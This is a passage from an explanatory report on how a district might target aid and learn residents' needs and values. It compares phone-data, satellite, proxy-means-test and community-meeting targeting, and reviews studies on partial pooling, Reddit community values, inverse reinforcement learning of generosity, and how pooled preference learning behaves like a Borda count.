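For example, suppose half of a country's households live in towns and consume $10 a day on average, and half live in villages and consume $6. In both places the standard deviation, a measure of how widely households vary around their average, is $2. A model that can only tell whether a household is in a town or a village will explain half the variance in consumption across the country, which is a correlation of 0.71. In a district with only villages, it will give every household the same score. Real models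 do better, but officials in a rural district should judge them by the rural figure.

The problem is well known from poverty maps based on satellite images. Researchers build these maps by training a model to predict the wealth of surveyed places from images, using signs such as lights at night, roads, and the amount of land under buildings. They then apply the model to places that no survey has reached. The maps have the great advantage of covering people who have no phone. However, in earlier work, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) found that much of the maps' accuracy came from telling urban areas from rural ones, and that the maps were substantially less accurate within either type of area. The errors may also favour some places over others. A model that uses bright streets and dense buildings as signs of wealth is likely to overestimate the wealth of a poor family in a city slum.

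A map also gives everyone in the same square the same score. In Cox's Bazar, Aiken and colleagues tested a map that combined satellite data with government statistics such as infant mortality, in squares of about one kilometre. Giving aid to the areas it marked as poorest would have reached 24 per cent of poor households, compared with 21 per cent by chance. Using smaller areas didn't help, because a typical neighbourhood overlapped only two squares. Across all of Togo, where areas differ more, aid to the poorest cantons (small administrative areas) would have reached 48 per cent of the poor, compared with 50 per cent using phone data and 29 per cent by chance.

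Maps may therefore suit the district better for choosing a village for a water point than for choosing families for grants. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (Gonzales Martinez and Cooray, 2025) describes supporting evidence from Malawi, where Gualavisi and Newhouse used satellite data and consumption surveys to rank villages by welfare. They achieved a correlation of 0.75, compared with at most 0.2 for traditional proxy means tests. But Gonzales Martinez and Cooray add that the work wasn't tested on data kept out of training, so 0.75 may be too high.

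Location can also improve a model based on household data. In Indonesia, Gonzales Martinez and Cooray used more than 1.5 million records from a government household survey to identify the poorest 40 per cent. They fitted a separate model for each cluster of neighbouring regions and included information about adjacent regions. Their method missed 20 per cent of the poor households, compared with 28 per cent for standard machine-learning models.

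### Three ways to choose recipients in Bangladesh

The census and survey in Cox's Bazar were part of an aid programme. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, used the phone predictions to pick 22,000 households and paid each about $300. Aiken and colleagues used the same population to compare phone-based targeting with the two methods aid programmes usually use. They believe theirs is the first direct comparison of all three.

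One of these methods was a proxy means test, which predicted consumption from 45 facts about a household, such as its size, number of rooms, roof material, and whether it owned a fridge or a boat. It explained 38 per cent of the variance in consumption, which is low for such a test. Other researchers have reported 53 per cent in Indonesia and 66 per cent in Peru, but those tests covered whole countries.

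The other was community-based targeting, which the team used in 180 neighbourhoods. At each meeting, 12 to 25 residents from different backgrounds drew a map of the area. They made a card for each household and hung the cards on a string in order of socio-economic status. The poorest fifth later received about $9 each, so the ranking had real but small consequences.

A hypothetical programme has 210 grants for 1,000 households, of which the 210 with the lowest consumption count as poor. The table shows how many grants would reach poor households under each method. It also gives each method's rank correlation with consumption, which measures how well the method ranked households, and how often it would pick the poor household from a random pair in which only one is poor.

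| Method | Rank correlation | Picks the poor one of a pair | Poor households reached, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 0.65 | 82% | 109 |
| Ten-question scorecard | 0.51 | 75% | 88 |
| Asset index | 0.46 | 73% | 84 |
| Phone data | 0.23 | 61% | 67 |
| Private ratings by neighbours and the household itself | 0.32 | 66% | 65 |
| Community meeting | 0.15 | 58% | 55 |
| Map of small areas | 0.09 | 55% | 50 |
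| Chance | 0.00 | 50% | 44 |

(The text of the article gives the scorecard's rank correlation as 0.41, but its table and chart both give 0.51.)

Even the best method misses nearly half the poor and gives 101 grants to better-off households. Phone data reach 23 more poor households than a lottery would. The researchers compared their proxy means test and meetings with those in earlier studies and found both about as accurate as expected for a programme that reaches a fifth of households. Targeting was also hard in this setting because wealth varies less within one small region than across a country. Combining phone data with the proxy means test did not improve on the test alone.

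The comparison probably overstates the accuracy of the proxy means test, though. Interviewers asked about the roof and the fridge in the same survey that measured consumption, when no grant depended on the answers. People may hide a fridge if they know it could lose them a grant. The researchers also kept every question that improved the predictions, including ones that a real programme might drop because they are easy to answer falsely. They expect a real test to be slightly less accurate.

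The methods also favour different people. The proxy means test tends to select large families, partly because the target is consumption per person. That could be unfair to small households, since eight people can share a stove and children eat less than adults. Adjusting consumption for both did not change the ranking of the three main methods. Among phone owners, the phone model favours people who make few calls and send few texts. It also favours households that their neighbours don't know well, so it may help find isolated people.

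### Were the meetings wrong?

The residents were asked to rank households by socio-economic status, not to predict consumption, and they may have had good reasons to rank a family low even though it consumed as much as the others. Widowhood is the clearest example. Residents at the meeting were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a household headed by a widow or widower than a similar household with the same consumption. The proxy means test and the phone model showed no such difference. A widow who lives on gifts from her brother may consume as much as her neighbours this month and still be in danger of hunger if he loses his job. Someone who defines need as needing protection from serious harm could reasonably prefer the residents' choices.

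But this can't explain most of the gap. If 100 of the 1,000 households had a widowed head, an extra 12 percentage points would give them 12 more places on the list, but the meetings reached 54 fewer poor households than the proxy means test. The evidence for the preference is also fairly weak, because it comes from one random split of the data in an analysis that examined more than 20 characteristics for each method. Some support comes from Indonesia, where researchers reported in 2025 that community members drew on private knowledge of particular households' difficulties.

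Aiken and colleagues also checked whether the meetings had picked out people who felt poor. The meetings' rankings had a correlation of 0.20 with how households rated their own wealth, only slightly higher than their correlation of 0.15 with consumption. The proxy means test did much better on this measure too, at 0.44, even though it was meant to predict consumption.

Neighbours in Cox's Bazar seem not to have known very much about one another's consumption. If they had known who was poor but not shared it in the public meetings, perhaps because they did not want to contradict a powerful neighbour, their private ratings should have been clearly more accurate. Private ratings did have a higher correlation with consumption, at 0.32, but that figure includes each household's rating of itself. Neighbours' ratings alone had a correlation of 0.23 and would have reached about 59 of the 210 poor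 households, against 55 for the meetings.

Timing may account for some of the rest. Interviewers measured consumption in March 2023 and the meetings took place in November, so a family could have become poorer in between. The meetings also provided no way to compare one neighbourhood with another. Most of the phone model's advantage over the meetings disappeared when the researchers looked for the poorest households within each neighbourhood. The proxy means test found 43 per cent of them, phone data 28 per cent and the meetings 26 per cent.

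Residents preferred the meetings. In a survey of 1,100 households in October 2024, 58 per cent were satisfied with how the meetings chose recipients and 32 per cent with how the phone programme did. The meetings seemed fair to 79 per cent and the phone programme to 45 per cent. The comparison is loose, because the phone grants were more than 30 times larger and had arrived months earlier. The researchers had also told residents almost nothing about how the phone method worked. The article prints ten randomly chosen answers to the question of how the phone programme picked people, and all ten respondents said they did not know. A district could explain the method better, but a method that uses 1,578 statistics would still be hard to explain to a family that had just missed out on $300.

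### What it costs to screen a household

A cheaper method leaves more money for grants. In Bangladesh, the proxy means test cost $1.25 per household plus $6,300 for training and equipment, while the meetings cost $2.33 per household plus $19,300. Phone-based targeting costs almost nothing for each additional phone once the model exists. However, both it and the proxy means test need a consumption survey, which cost $46,600, to train the model.

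For a budget of $5 million and 100,000 households, Aiken and colleagues estimated that screening would cost $177,900 with the proxy means test and $46,600 with phone data. Each of 21,000 recipients would then get $229 with the test or $236 with phone data. To decide whether the extra $7 makes up for phone data's less accurate choice of recipients, they gave more weight to the poor, using the same formula as in the example of households A and B, with ρ set to 3. An extra dollar is then worth eight times as much to someone who lives on $3 a day as to someone who lives on $6. On this measure, the proxy means test achieved 58.5 per cent of the gain from choosing recipients perfectly at no cost. Phone data achieved 45.1 per cent, the meetings 38.8 per cent and a lottery 32.6 per cent.

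The result was different for an earlier programme in Togo, which Aiken, Bellue and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2022. In 2021 GiveDirectly and Togo's government gave cash to the poorest 29 per cent of about 207,000 households, again with a budget of about $5 million. Phone data achieved 68.1 per cent of the possible gain and the proxy means test 65.7 per cent. The budget had to cover twice as many households, and the phone predictions were better, with a rank correlation of 0.44. The Togo analysis left out everyone whose phone records the researchers could not match, which favours the phone method. But it also seems to understate the cost of the proxy means test, which favours the test. The article gives a price of $4.00 per household in Togo, but its total of $311,650 matches a price of $1.25. At $4.00 the total would be about $881,000.

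The budget for each household screened matters most in choosing between phone data and a proxy means test. The table shows the budget below which phone data do more good.

| | Proxy means test costs $1.25 | Proxy means test costs $4.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as in Bangladesh | $4 | $15 |
| Accuracy as in Togo | $31 | $51 |

A test that costs $1.25 per household uses up most of a programme's money if it has $2 for every household it must screen, but hardly any if it has $100. Aiken and colleagues calculated the budget per household above which a proxy means test is a better choice than phone data. This threshold ranged from $15 to $51, depending on which country's figures they used. They then compared it with what 95 countries spend on cash assistance. Spending was high enough to favour the proxy means test across the whole range in 66 countries, and low enough to favour phone data in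 10. In the other 19, the better choice depended on which threshold was used. Single programmes are often much smaller than a national budget. A typical one in Bangladesh has between $0.73 and $7.59 per household, which would favour phone data if it had to screen the whole country.

The phone method costs less than the proxy means test only if the census is left out of its cost. The $46,600 figure covers the consumption survey but not the researchers' time or the census, which the team used to get people's phone numbers. Including the census would raise the cost to $177,900, the same as the proxy means test, which is far more accurate. Phone-based targeting therefore saves money only if a programme can get phone numbers without visiting every household.

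### How fast predictions go out of date

Predictions become less accurate over time for two reasons. First, a household's circumstances change, as when a family that was comfortable in March loses its boat in June. Second, the signs a model relies on can become less informative. Owning a smartphone may be a sign of wealth when the model is trained, but only a weak one five years later.

*Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) measured how quickly proxy means tests lose accuracy, using national survey data from six low- and middle-income countries. Its main result, as quoted in the Bangladesh article, is that accuracy falls by an average of 9 percentage points for each year the data are out of date. If the test in Cox's Bazar lost accuracy at that rate, the share of poor households it reached would fall from 52 per cent to 34 per cent in two years, hardly better than the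 32 per cent for fresh phone data. Governments typically repeat these tests only every few years, so a fair comparison should use the accuracy of a test that is a year or two old.

Sudden shocks reduce a model's accuracy more than gradual ageing does. World Bank researchers explain that models based on housing, assets, education and family size fail in a crisis because a family can lose much of its income while its house and possessions stay the same. A more sophisticated algorithm can't solve this because the data don't capture the lost income. If the rains fail in the district, a proxy means test will give almost the same scores as the year before, even though many more people need food.

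Phone records might do better, because people can cut back on calls and credit within days. However, Aiken and colleagues could not test whether phone records detect changes over time, because each country in the four-country study had only one round of survey data, and the weak results for food security are not encouraging. The link between phone use and poverty also changes, so a phone model needs new survey data from time to time. It can also be hard to know which model will stay accurate. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* reports on a contest to estimate poverty in years without consumption data, and concludes that choosing the right model can be as difficult as building it.

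### People without phones, and consent

A household with no phone has no records to score. In Cox's Bazar, only 4 per cent of the surveyed households had no phone, and they consumed slightly more per person than the rest ($6.49 a day against $6.15). In all, the phone method could not score 6 per cent of households, some because they gave no number or refused consent and others because the phone companies had no matching records. The researchers gave all of these households the lowest priority. Elsewhere, people without phones may be the very poorest, but the four-country study included only phone users.

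People also share phones. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) cites research on the practice in Ghana and in Indian cities. If a widow makes her calls on her son's phone, a model will score their combined phone use as one person's. The district should therefore have another way to assess need, such as a short interview, for anyone who has no phone of their own or thinks the model scored them wrongly.

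Aiken and colleagues took considerable care over privacy. They asked households for permission to use their phone records and got approval from the telecoms regulator. Phone company staff ran the researchers' code on company premises, so the researchers, the charity and the government never saw anyone's call records. But consent is not entirely voluntary when refusing puts a household last in line for $300. The people at the other end of each call also never gave their consent.

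Consent gets harder to obtain as programmes grow. The researchers could ask for permission because their staff were already visiting households. A government that wanted to screen 41 million households cheaply would have to skip those visits. It could invite people to apply by text message and agree to the use of their records, but it would miss anyone who didn't see the message or couldn't read it. It could instead have the phone companies score every subscriber without their consent.

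## Learning the values of several communities at once

Whatever evidence the district uses, it has to decide how much weight to give findings from one village when judging another. Interviews with 250 people may be enough to judge a village by itself, but with only ten, officials would also have to rely on what they know about other villages, whose residents may live differently and care about different things.

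### Three designs

Suppose surveyors ask people across a district whether they lack safe drinking water, and half say yes. In one village they interview only ten people, and eight say yes. The simplest design uses one model for all the villages and estimates the share without safe water at 0.5 everywhere. Another design fits a separate model to each village and estimates 0.8 for this one. Partial pooling combines each community's own data with data from all the others, giving the community's own data more weight when there is more of it.

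The weight depends on two kinds of variation. Suppose the true share varies between villages with a variance of 0.01, so that a typical village is about 0.1 away from the district's average. Within a village, answers vary with a variance of 0.25, the figure for a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. The average of n answers then has a sampling variance of 0.25/n, and partial pooling gives the village's own average a weight of

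w = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.25/n) = n / (n + 25)

The estimate gives weight w to the village's own average and 1 − w to the district's. If the village's average is 0.8 and the district's is 0.5, then with 10 answers from the village, w is 0.29 and the estimate is 0.29 × 0.8 + 0.71 × 0.5 = 0.59. With 250 answers, w is 0.91 and the estimate is 0.77. The less data a village has, the closer its estimate is to the district's average.

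The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) each design would have if officials used it in many such villages.

| Answers from the village | One figure for all | The village's own average | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 250 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With ten answers from a village, partial pooling has the smallest error on average across all villages, and ignoring the village's own data is better than using it alone. But if the true share in this village is 0.8, which is very unusual, partial pooling will typically miss by about 0.22, more than an estimate from the village's ten answers alone would. Partial pooling therefore makes some of its largest errors in exceptional villages, including some of those in most danger.

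This matters if money depends on the estimate. Suppose the district builds water points wherever the estimate exceeds 0.65. A village with ten answers could never qualify, because even if all ten people lacked safe water, the estimate would be only 0.64. Villages far from the road would lose out because surveyors rarely reach them. Forty more interviews would solve the problem, since a village where 80 per cent of 50 people lack safe water gets an estimate of 0.70. If a hamlet has only ten households and eight of them lack safe water, the district shouldn't adjust the figure once surveyors have visited all ten, because no households are left to estimate.

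Officials can also pull a village's estimate towards the average for similar villages instead of the average for the whole district. If remote villages average 0.7 and vary among themselves as much as villages in general, ten answers from a remote village give an estimate of 0.73 instead of 0.59. But somebody has to decide which villages are similar, and the analyst needs a fair number of communities, more than two or three, to estimate how much they differ.

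How much to pool data across communities also depends on what the district is estimating. Max-Neef held that needs are the same everywhere and only the satisfiers, the ways of meeting those needs, change. If he was right, the district should pool heavily when it estimates how much dirty water harms children, and much less when it estimates whether residents would use a borehole.

### One model or fifteen on Reddit

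Online communities allow a direct comparison of the two extreme designs. Reddit is a website of thousands of forums, called subreddits, whose users vote comments up or down. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits on gaming, science, politics, personal advice and general questions. Half the comments scored in the top 5 per cent of their subreddit and half in the bottom 70 per cent, and models had to tell the two groups apart. Leaving out the comments in between made the labels more reliable, but made the task easier than ranking everything people post.

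The researchers trained each type of model once on all the subreddits together and once on each subreddit separately. They scored it by how often it ranked a randomly chosen popular comment above an unpopular one, where guessing gives 0.50. Separate training raised the score of logistic regression, a simple model, from 0.65 to 0.69, but raised the score of XLNet, the best model, only from 0.71 to 0.72. XLNet is a language model that had already been trained on a large amount of other text. The researchers say that separate models scored higher for every type, but their results include a tie at 0.70 for a partly retrained XLNet. The separate models' scores also varied between subreddits by about 0.05, so a gain of 0.01 is very small.

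Each subreddit supplied about 4,000 comments for training, far more than any village survey provides. With only 50 comments per subreddit, the separate models would probably have done worse than a single pooled model. Goyal and colleagues did not test partial pooling, which would be most useful when each community has so little data.

The subreddits rewarded different things. Supportive and polite language was the strongest sign of a popular comment in the advice forums, but counted slightly against a comment in gaming, science and politics. Talking about oneself helped in the advice forums but hurt in science. A single model that averages over these differences will learn that politeness hardly matters, which is wrong for nearly every subreddit.

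General-purpose language models judged comments poorly when given only a description of the subreddit. The best, GPT-4o, scored 0.58, or 0.60 when also shown three labelled comments from the subreddit. With the simplest instructions, these models missed more than 80 per cent of the popular comments. GPT-4o often rejected short jokes, swearing and references that only regulars would understand. Models about a hundredth of the size scored 0.64 and 0.65 after training on the subreddit's own comments. The large models tested are now old, but the result fits the findings on simulated survey respondents, whose answers mostly described a generic American.

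Votes reflect what readers liked, but also when a comment appeared and how many people saw it. The study therefore mainly measures readers' tastes. Readers of a personal finance forum may upvote a funny story about debt even if most of them need to know how to deal with a debt collector.

In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues tried to name the values that online communities reward. They took 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022, and asked GPT-4o for up to three keywords explaining why each comment was popular. Grouping similar keywords produced 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. Only humour and being relatable were common to at least three-quarters of the subreddits in both years. Two people checked 160 comments by hand and found that 77 per cent of the values GPT-4o had assigned were present in the comments.

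Existing software for detecting supportive or polite behaviour missed 82 per cent of the study's values on average, which shows how narrow ready-made measures can be. The study also found most of the values identified in earlier surveys of Reddit's users and moderators, which suggests that the keywords reflect something people recognise. However, GPT-4o labelled only popular comments, so although humour appeared in about half of those from 2016, it may be just as common in comments that nobody upvoted. Humour and brevity are also tastes in reading more than values, and the method cannot identify needs.

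### Learning generosity from a cooking game

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could learn a group's values by observing its members, as a child does. The researchers recruited 300 American adults online; 190 described themselves as White and 110 as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to be more generous, because earlier research had described Latino culture as more concerned with the welfare of the group.

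Each participant played three one-minute rounds of a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game about running a kitchen. Two chefs worked on separate sides of the kitchen, and each scored 10 points for every onion soup they delivered. Each soup took three onions. In the first round, the participant had the easy side, with the onions near the stove, while the other chef had to walk much further. The participant could help by leaving an onion on a counter between the two sides, but this left less time to make soup. Participants did not know that the other chef was a computer program, which signalled for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed.

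Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. If the two groups actually shared at the same rate, a difference this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments.

In the second round, participants moved to the hard side. The program gave onions to a random half of them and none to the rest. When they returned to the easy side for the third round, those who had received help shared roughly twice as much as before, and the others shared about the same amount. The gap between Latino and White participants was statistically significant only in the first round. Generosity in this game therefore depended on recent experience, even one minute of it, as well as on background.

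The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to train a separate agent on each group's first round. They cut the recordings into 2,958 short sequences, each running from when someone picked up an onion to when they put it down. In 476 of these, the onion went to the other chef. The reward function was a small neural network that scored each moment of the game from 18 numbers, such as the chef's distance from the stove and whether there was an onion on the shared counter. For comparison, the team trained one agent only on sequences that ended in sharing and another only on the rest.

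The agents came out in the expected order. On a scale from 0 for the agent that never saw sharing to 1 for the one that saw nothing else, the value of the other chef having an onion was 0.27 for the agent trained on Latino participants and 0.08 for the one trained on White participants. (Many other reward functions would fit the same behaviour, so these numbers are not measurements of what anyone felt.)

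The team ran two further tests of whether the agents could apply what they had learned in other settings. In the first, the team changed the kitchen layout in six ways, so that sharing an onion sometimes took fewer steps than cooking with it and sometimes more. The Latino-trained agent's reward function favoured sharing more than the White-trained agent's did in every layout.

The second test was a game in which, at each of 100 steps, an agent could keep its savings or give one unit to a poorer agent. Both agents had random expenses, and the richer one received a much larger salary from time to time. The Latino-trained agent gave more often, and still did when the researchers changed the length of the game and the chances of a large expense.

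The money game is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers built in the similarity between money and onions by reusing the reward for "other agent has onion" as the reward for the other agent having money, so the agents did not have to infer it. The two agents therefore started the game with values of 0.27 and 0.08 on the other agent having money, and it is no surprise that the first gave more. No human played the money game or the new kitchens, so nobody knows whether Latino participants would have been more generous in them. Oliveira and colleagues recommend testing this. They also cite a study in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

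Rajesh Rao, the senior researcher, says in the University of Washington's account of the work that the approach would scale with more data from more cultures, and that a company could use it to adapt a model to a culture before deploying it there. He may be right, but the experiment covered only two groups and one kind of behaviour, in a game where generosity cost nobody any money.

### What the group average hides

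Knowing which group a participant belonged to says very little about how much that person shared. The variance between the groups comes from the share of participants in each and the gap between their averages:

(110/300) × (190/300) × (0.24 − 0.14)² = 0.0023

Sharing had standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21 within the two groups, which give an average variance of 0.057. The group label therefore explains 0.0023 of the total variance of 0.059, or about 4 per cent. Guessing the overall average for every participant would typically be wrong by 0.243 onions per soup, and guessing the average of each participant's group would reduce that error only to 0.238.

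An average of 0.24 could mean that everybody gave away an onion for every four soups, or that a quarter of people gave one for every soup and the rest gave none. The standard deviation would be zero in the first case and 0.43 in the second. The actual standard deviation was 0.28, between the two, so the Latino participants probably included both people who shared a lot and people who shared nothing. An agent trained on all of them together learns a single compromise between these behaviors.

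Part of the gap may also reflect gender rather than culture. Men shared more than women, and the Latino group was 48 per cent male, compared with 22 per cent of the White group. The supplement gives the difference between men and women as "about 10%". If that means 0.10 onions per soup, the extra men would account for about a quarter of the gap between the groups. The researchers report that the Latino participants were still significantly more generous after controlling for gender, age and politics. But they trained the agents on the unadjusted recordings, so what the agents learned from the Latino group partly reflects its higher share of men.

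The study inferred how willing people were to help a stranger in a game. That is a value in a limited sense, but it is not a need, and a district could do harm by confusing the two. Suppose officials learn that people in one village share food more than people elsewhere, and cut its food aid because they expect neighbours to help. Most families might be fine, but a family that has quarrelled with its neighbours would go hungry, and the village's average would not show it.

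### Finding the groups in people's choices

Oliveira and colleagues defined their groups before looking at any behaviour. In a 2025 study of Swiss train travellers, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead grouped people by the choices they made. Using three sets of weights rather than one raised the share of choices matched from 80.7 to 84.5 per cent.

Their framework has two parts, a grounding and a value system. The whole society shares the grounding, which defines what each value means in a particular setting by ranking the options on that value alone. For saving time, for example, a faster route ranks above a slower one. A value system combines these rankings using the weights that one person or group gives each value.

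They judged a set of groups in two ways. Representativeness is the share of each person's choices that the weights of their group predict correctly, averaged over everyone. Conciseness measures whether the groups are really distinct. To calculate it, the researchers take the two most similar groups and find how often their weights favour different routes. If two groups always favour the same route, conciseness is zero and one of the groups is redundant. Their index combines the two measures:

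index = conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

With three groups, conciseness was 0.429 and the index was 0.429 / 0.155 = 2.77. The index was higher with two groups, although they represented only 81.5 per cent of choices, which implies that their weights disagreed on more than half of the route pairs. The researchers still preferred three groups because the gain in representativeness was easier to see.

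The algorithm alternates between assigning travellers to groups and refitting each group's weights. As it does so, it pushes the two most similar groups apart and penalises any grounding of the three values that departs from the researchers' definitions. Because it can get stuck on a poor solution, it also keeps several candidates, makes random changes such as adding or removing a group, and retains the better results. It always used as many groups as the researchers allowed, up to twelve, so its results cannot establish how many kinds of traveller there are.

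The researchers chose the three values and defined comfort themselves. They called a route more comfortable if it had fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In 28 per cent of cases, one route was better on only one of these measures, and they let the algorithm determine which route counted as more comfortable. With a single group, the algorithm put nearly all the weight on comfort. The researchers suspect that this freedom led it to attribute choices to comfort that had other causes. The same may have happened in the largest of the three groups, which seemed to care about almost nothing but comfort.

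Going from one group to three improved the match by about a third of a choice per traveller, out of nine. Some improvement would occur even if the groups reflected no real differences between travellers, because the algorithm assigned people to groups using the same choices it was trying to match. On average, a traveller who tossed a coin each time would agree with any one rule on half of his choices, but with whichever of two opposite rules fit him better on 64 per cent. A fairer test would assign each traveller to a group using six choices and then predict the other three, but the paper doesn't describe one.

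A result in the supplement raises the same doubt. The researchers trained a neural network on everyone's choices together, without giving it any named values, and it matched 96.4 per cent of them. This could mean that the travellers mostly wanted the same thing, and that a weighted sum of three values was too simple to describe it. If so, one model for all would be the best design. But a network of the size they describe has roughly 2,700 adjustable numbers, and there were only 3,492 choices, so it may have memorised many of them. Testing the network on choices kept out of training would show which explanation is right.

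The researchers call the weights they recovered value systems, though for a train journey they are closer to tastes. The framework would be more useful to a district if residents defined the values. That might expose a problem the researchers acknowledge, that people from different cultures may not share a grounding for each value. "Security" could mean a full grain store in one village and a police post in the next. A model that assumed one definition would treat a disagreement about the word's meaning as a difference in priorities.

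### From single choices to sequences of actions

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from single decisions, such as choosing a train, to sequences of actions, such as those involved in looking after a well. People compare two sequences, saying which better serves each value and which they prefer overall. The algorithm learns a grounding and groups as before, and also learns how to act on behalf of each group. As it learns, people compare sequences drawn from its own attempts, so their feedback applies to the behaviour it would actually produce.

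The researchers tested this on simulated agents in two small artificial worlds. In one, 15 firefighters weighed following professional practice against saving lives at any cost. In the other, 28 drivers weighed reaching their destination against safety and comfort. This time the researchers kept half of the original comparisons out of training. The new algorithm correctly predicted 96.8 per cent of the firefighters' held-out preferences and 90.8 per cent of the drivers'. The 2025 method predicted 91.5 and 77.1 per cent, which is another reason for a held-out test on the Swiss data.

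The new algorithm also found fewer groups than the researchers had built in. The firefighters had five different sets of weights, but the algorithm found only four groups in eight out of ten runs. The drivers had 14 sets, and it found between four and six groups. Small minorities can therefore disappear into a larger group, although this is not necessarily a fault, because people with similar weights may want the same thing done.

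These results come from an easy test, because the simulated agents obeyed the method's assumptions. They shared a grounding and combined their values by adding them up with fixed weights. The algorithm recovered numbers that the researchers had chosen, so the study does not yet provide evidence about anybody's needs, values or tastes. Each simulated firefighter also supplied 300 comparisons before the algorithm started asking about its own attempts, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real uses would require fewer questions. If a villager answered only ten, the algorithm would have to guess nearly everything about her from the group it put her in.

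## Combining the needs of people who differ

Suppose the district has identified the groups in a village and knows exactly how much each project would help each household. It can still pay for only one project, and its choice depends on how it combines these facts.

### One village, three answers

Group A makes up 60 per cent of the households. Group B makes up the other 40 per cent and already has a good well. In the table, utility is how far a project would meet a household's needs, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

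| Project | Utility for group A | Utility for group B | Borda points per household | Average utility | Utility of the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.0 |
| Clinic | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| Cash | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Water wins under majority rule because group A ranks it first and outvotes group B, which ranks the projects in the opposite order. Water also wins under the Borda count, which, with three options, gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. An official who wants the highest average utility will build the clinic (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74). One who wants the worse-off group to do as well as possible will hand out cash, which gives everyone a utility of at least 0.6.

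The officials already know everything in the table, so more data would not settle the matter. Choosing water over the clinic gives each household in group A 0.1 more and each household in group B 0.5 less. Choosing cash over the clinic gives each household in group B 0.1 more and each household in group A 0.3 less. Whether either exchange is fair is a moral question. Most people would probably pick the clinic as a reasonable compromise, but they would be relying on a view about fairness that isn't in the table.

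### Comparing one household's utility with another's

A household's choices show how it ranks the projects and, if its choices sometimes vary, how strongly it prefers one to another, but not whether its preference is stronger than its neighbour's. Because choices reveal only β times a difference in utility, an analyst could multiply all of group B's utilities by five and divide its β by five without changing any prediction. Cash would then average 1.56 and the clinic 1.54, so she would recommend cash.

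Anyone who averages utilities therefore has to assume that a unit means the same for everybody. In this village a rough assumption is enough, because the clinic has the highest average as long as one of group B's units is worth between 0.3 and 4.5 of group A's. Giving group B's units more weight could mean that its households really gain more than their estimated utilities, or that the district cares more about them because they are poorer. The calculation is the same in both cases, and records of choices can't establish either.

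Helping the worse-off group requires a different assumption, about which group is worse off. Suppose the analyst forgot that group B owns some land, and should have added 0.2 to all its utilities. With this correction, the clinic would leave the worse-off group at 0.7 and cash would leave it at 0.6, so an official who wants to help that group would choose the clinic. An official who goes by the average would make the same choice as before, because the correction raises every project's average by 0.08.

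Majority rule and the Borda count use only rankings, so they give a household with little at stake the same say as one with a great deal at stake. The Borda count also treats every step in a ranking as equal. For example, each household in group A prefers water to the clinic by 0.1, and each household in group B prefers the clinic to water by 0.5, but both preferences earn the same number of points.

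Analysts sometimes rescale utilities so that everyone's best option scores 1 and everyone's worst scores 0. The clinic then has the highest average (0.78) and is also best for the worse-off group. But rescaling assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, so a family with a dying child counts no more than a family that would like a shorter walk. Measurable harms, such as child deaths or hours spent fetching water, are easier to compare, which is one advantage of aiming at needs instead of preferences. Even then, someone has to decide how many hours of fetching water are as bad as a child's death.

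### The Borda count inside preference learning

Companies that train language models on human comparisons usually pool everyone's answers and fit one reward function, as if a single person had given them all. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this function ranks options as a Borda count would, by the share of comparisons each option wins. Their proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the options, and a function that can give any option any score.

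If the village's households always pick the project that does more for them, water wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, the clinic 50 per cent and cash 40 per cent. Fitting the noisy-choice model with β = 1 gives water a utility of 0.27, the clinic 0 and cash −0.27. These utilities look like a mild general preference for water, although 40 per cent of households would get nothing from it. By fitting the model, the analyst would also have used a voting rule that nobody had chosen.

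Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training on pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly better for most users but much worse for the poorer ones, who may need the grant to afford college.

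Another of their theorems shows that pooling does rank options by average utility when people's departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every option. The village fails this condition because its two groups are far apart on water and agree exactly on cash.

They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. A second village shows why. Its group A is the same as before, but its group B gets 0.5 from water, 0.55 from the clinic and 0.6 from cash. Every household gives the same answers as in the first village, but water has the highest average utility, 0.80 compared with 0.76 for the clinic.

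The Borda count also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list of options. Suppose officials add a smaller clinic, which every household ranks just below the full-sized one. The full-sized clinic now wins 67 per cent of its comparisons and water still wins 60 per cent, so the district builds the full-sized clinic.

People can also gain by lying. If group B's households falsely rank the clinic first, it gets 1.4 points per household and beats water. Group A could defend itself by ranking the clinic last, but if it did so while group B answered honestly, cash would win, which is group A's least favorite option.

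As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a spread of scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some people had judged a chatbot's answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers' visible features explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77 per cent for harmlessness alone, but only 53 per cent when the two sets were mixed. The method therefore detected the split without information about which criterion each person had used. In the district, a wide spread for water would be a reason to find out which households don't want it, and why.

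### How far the average can fall

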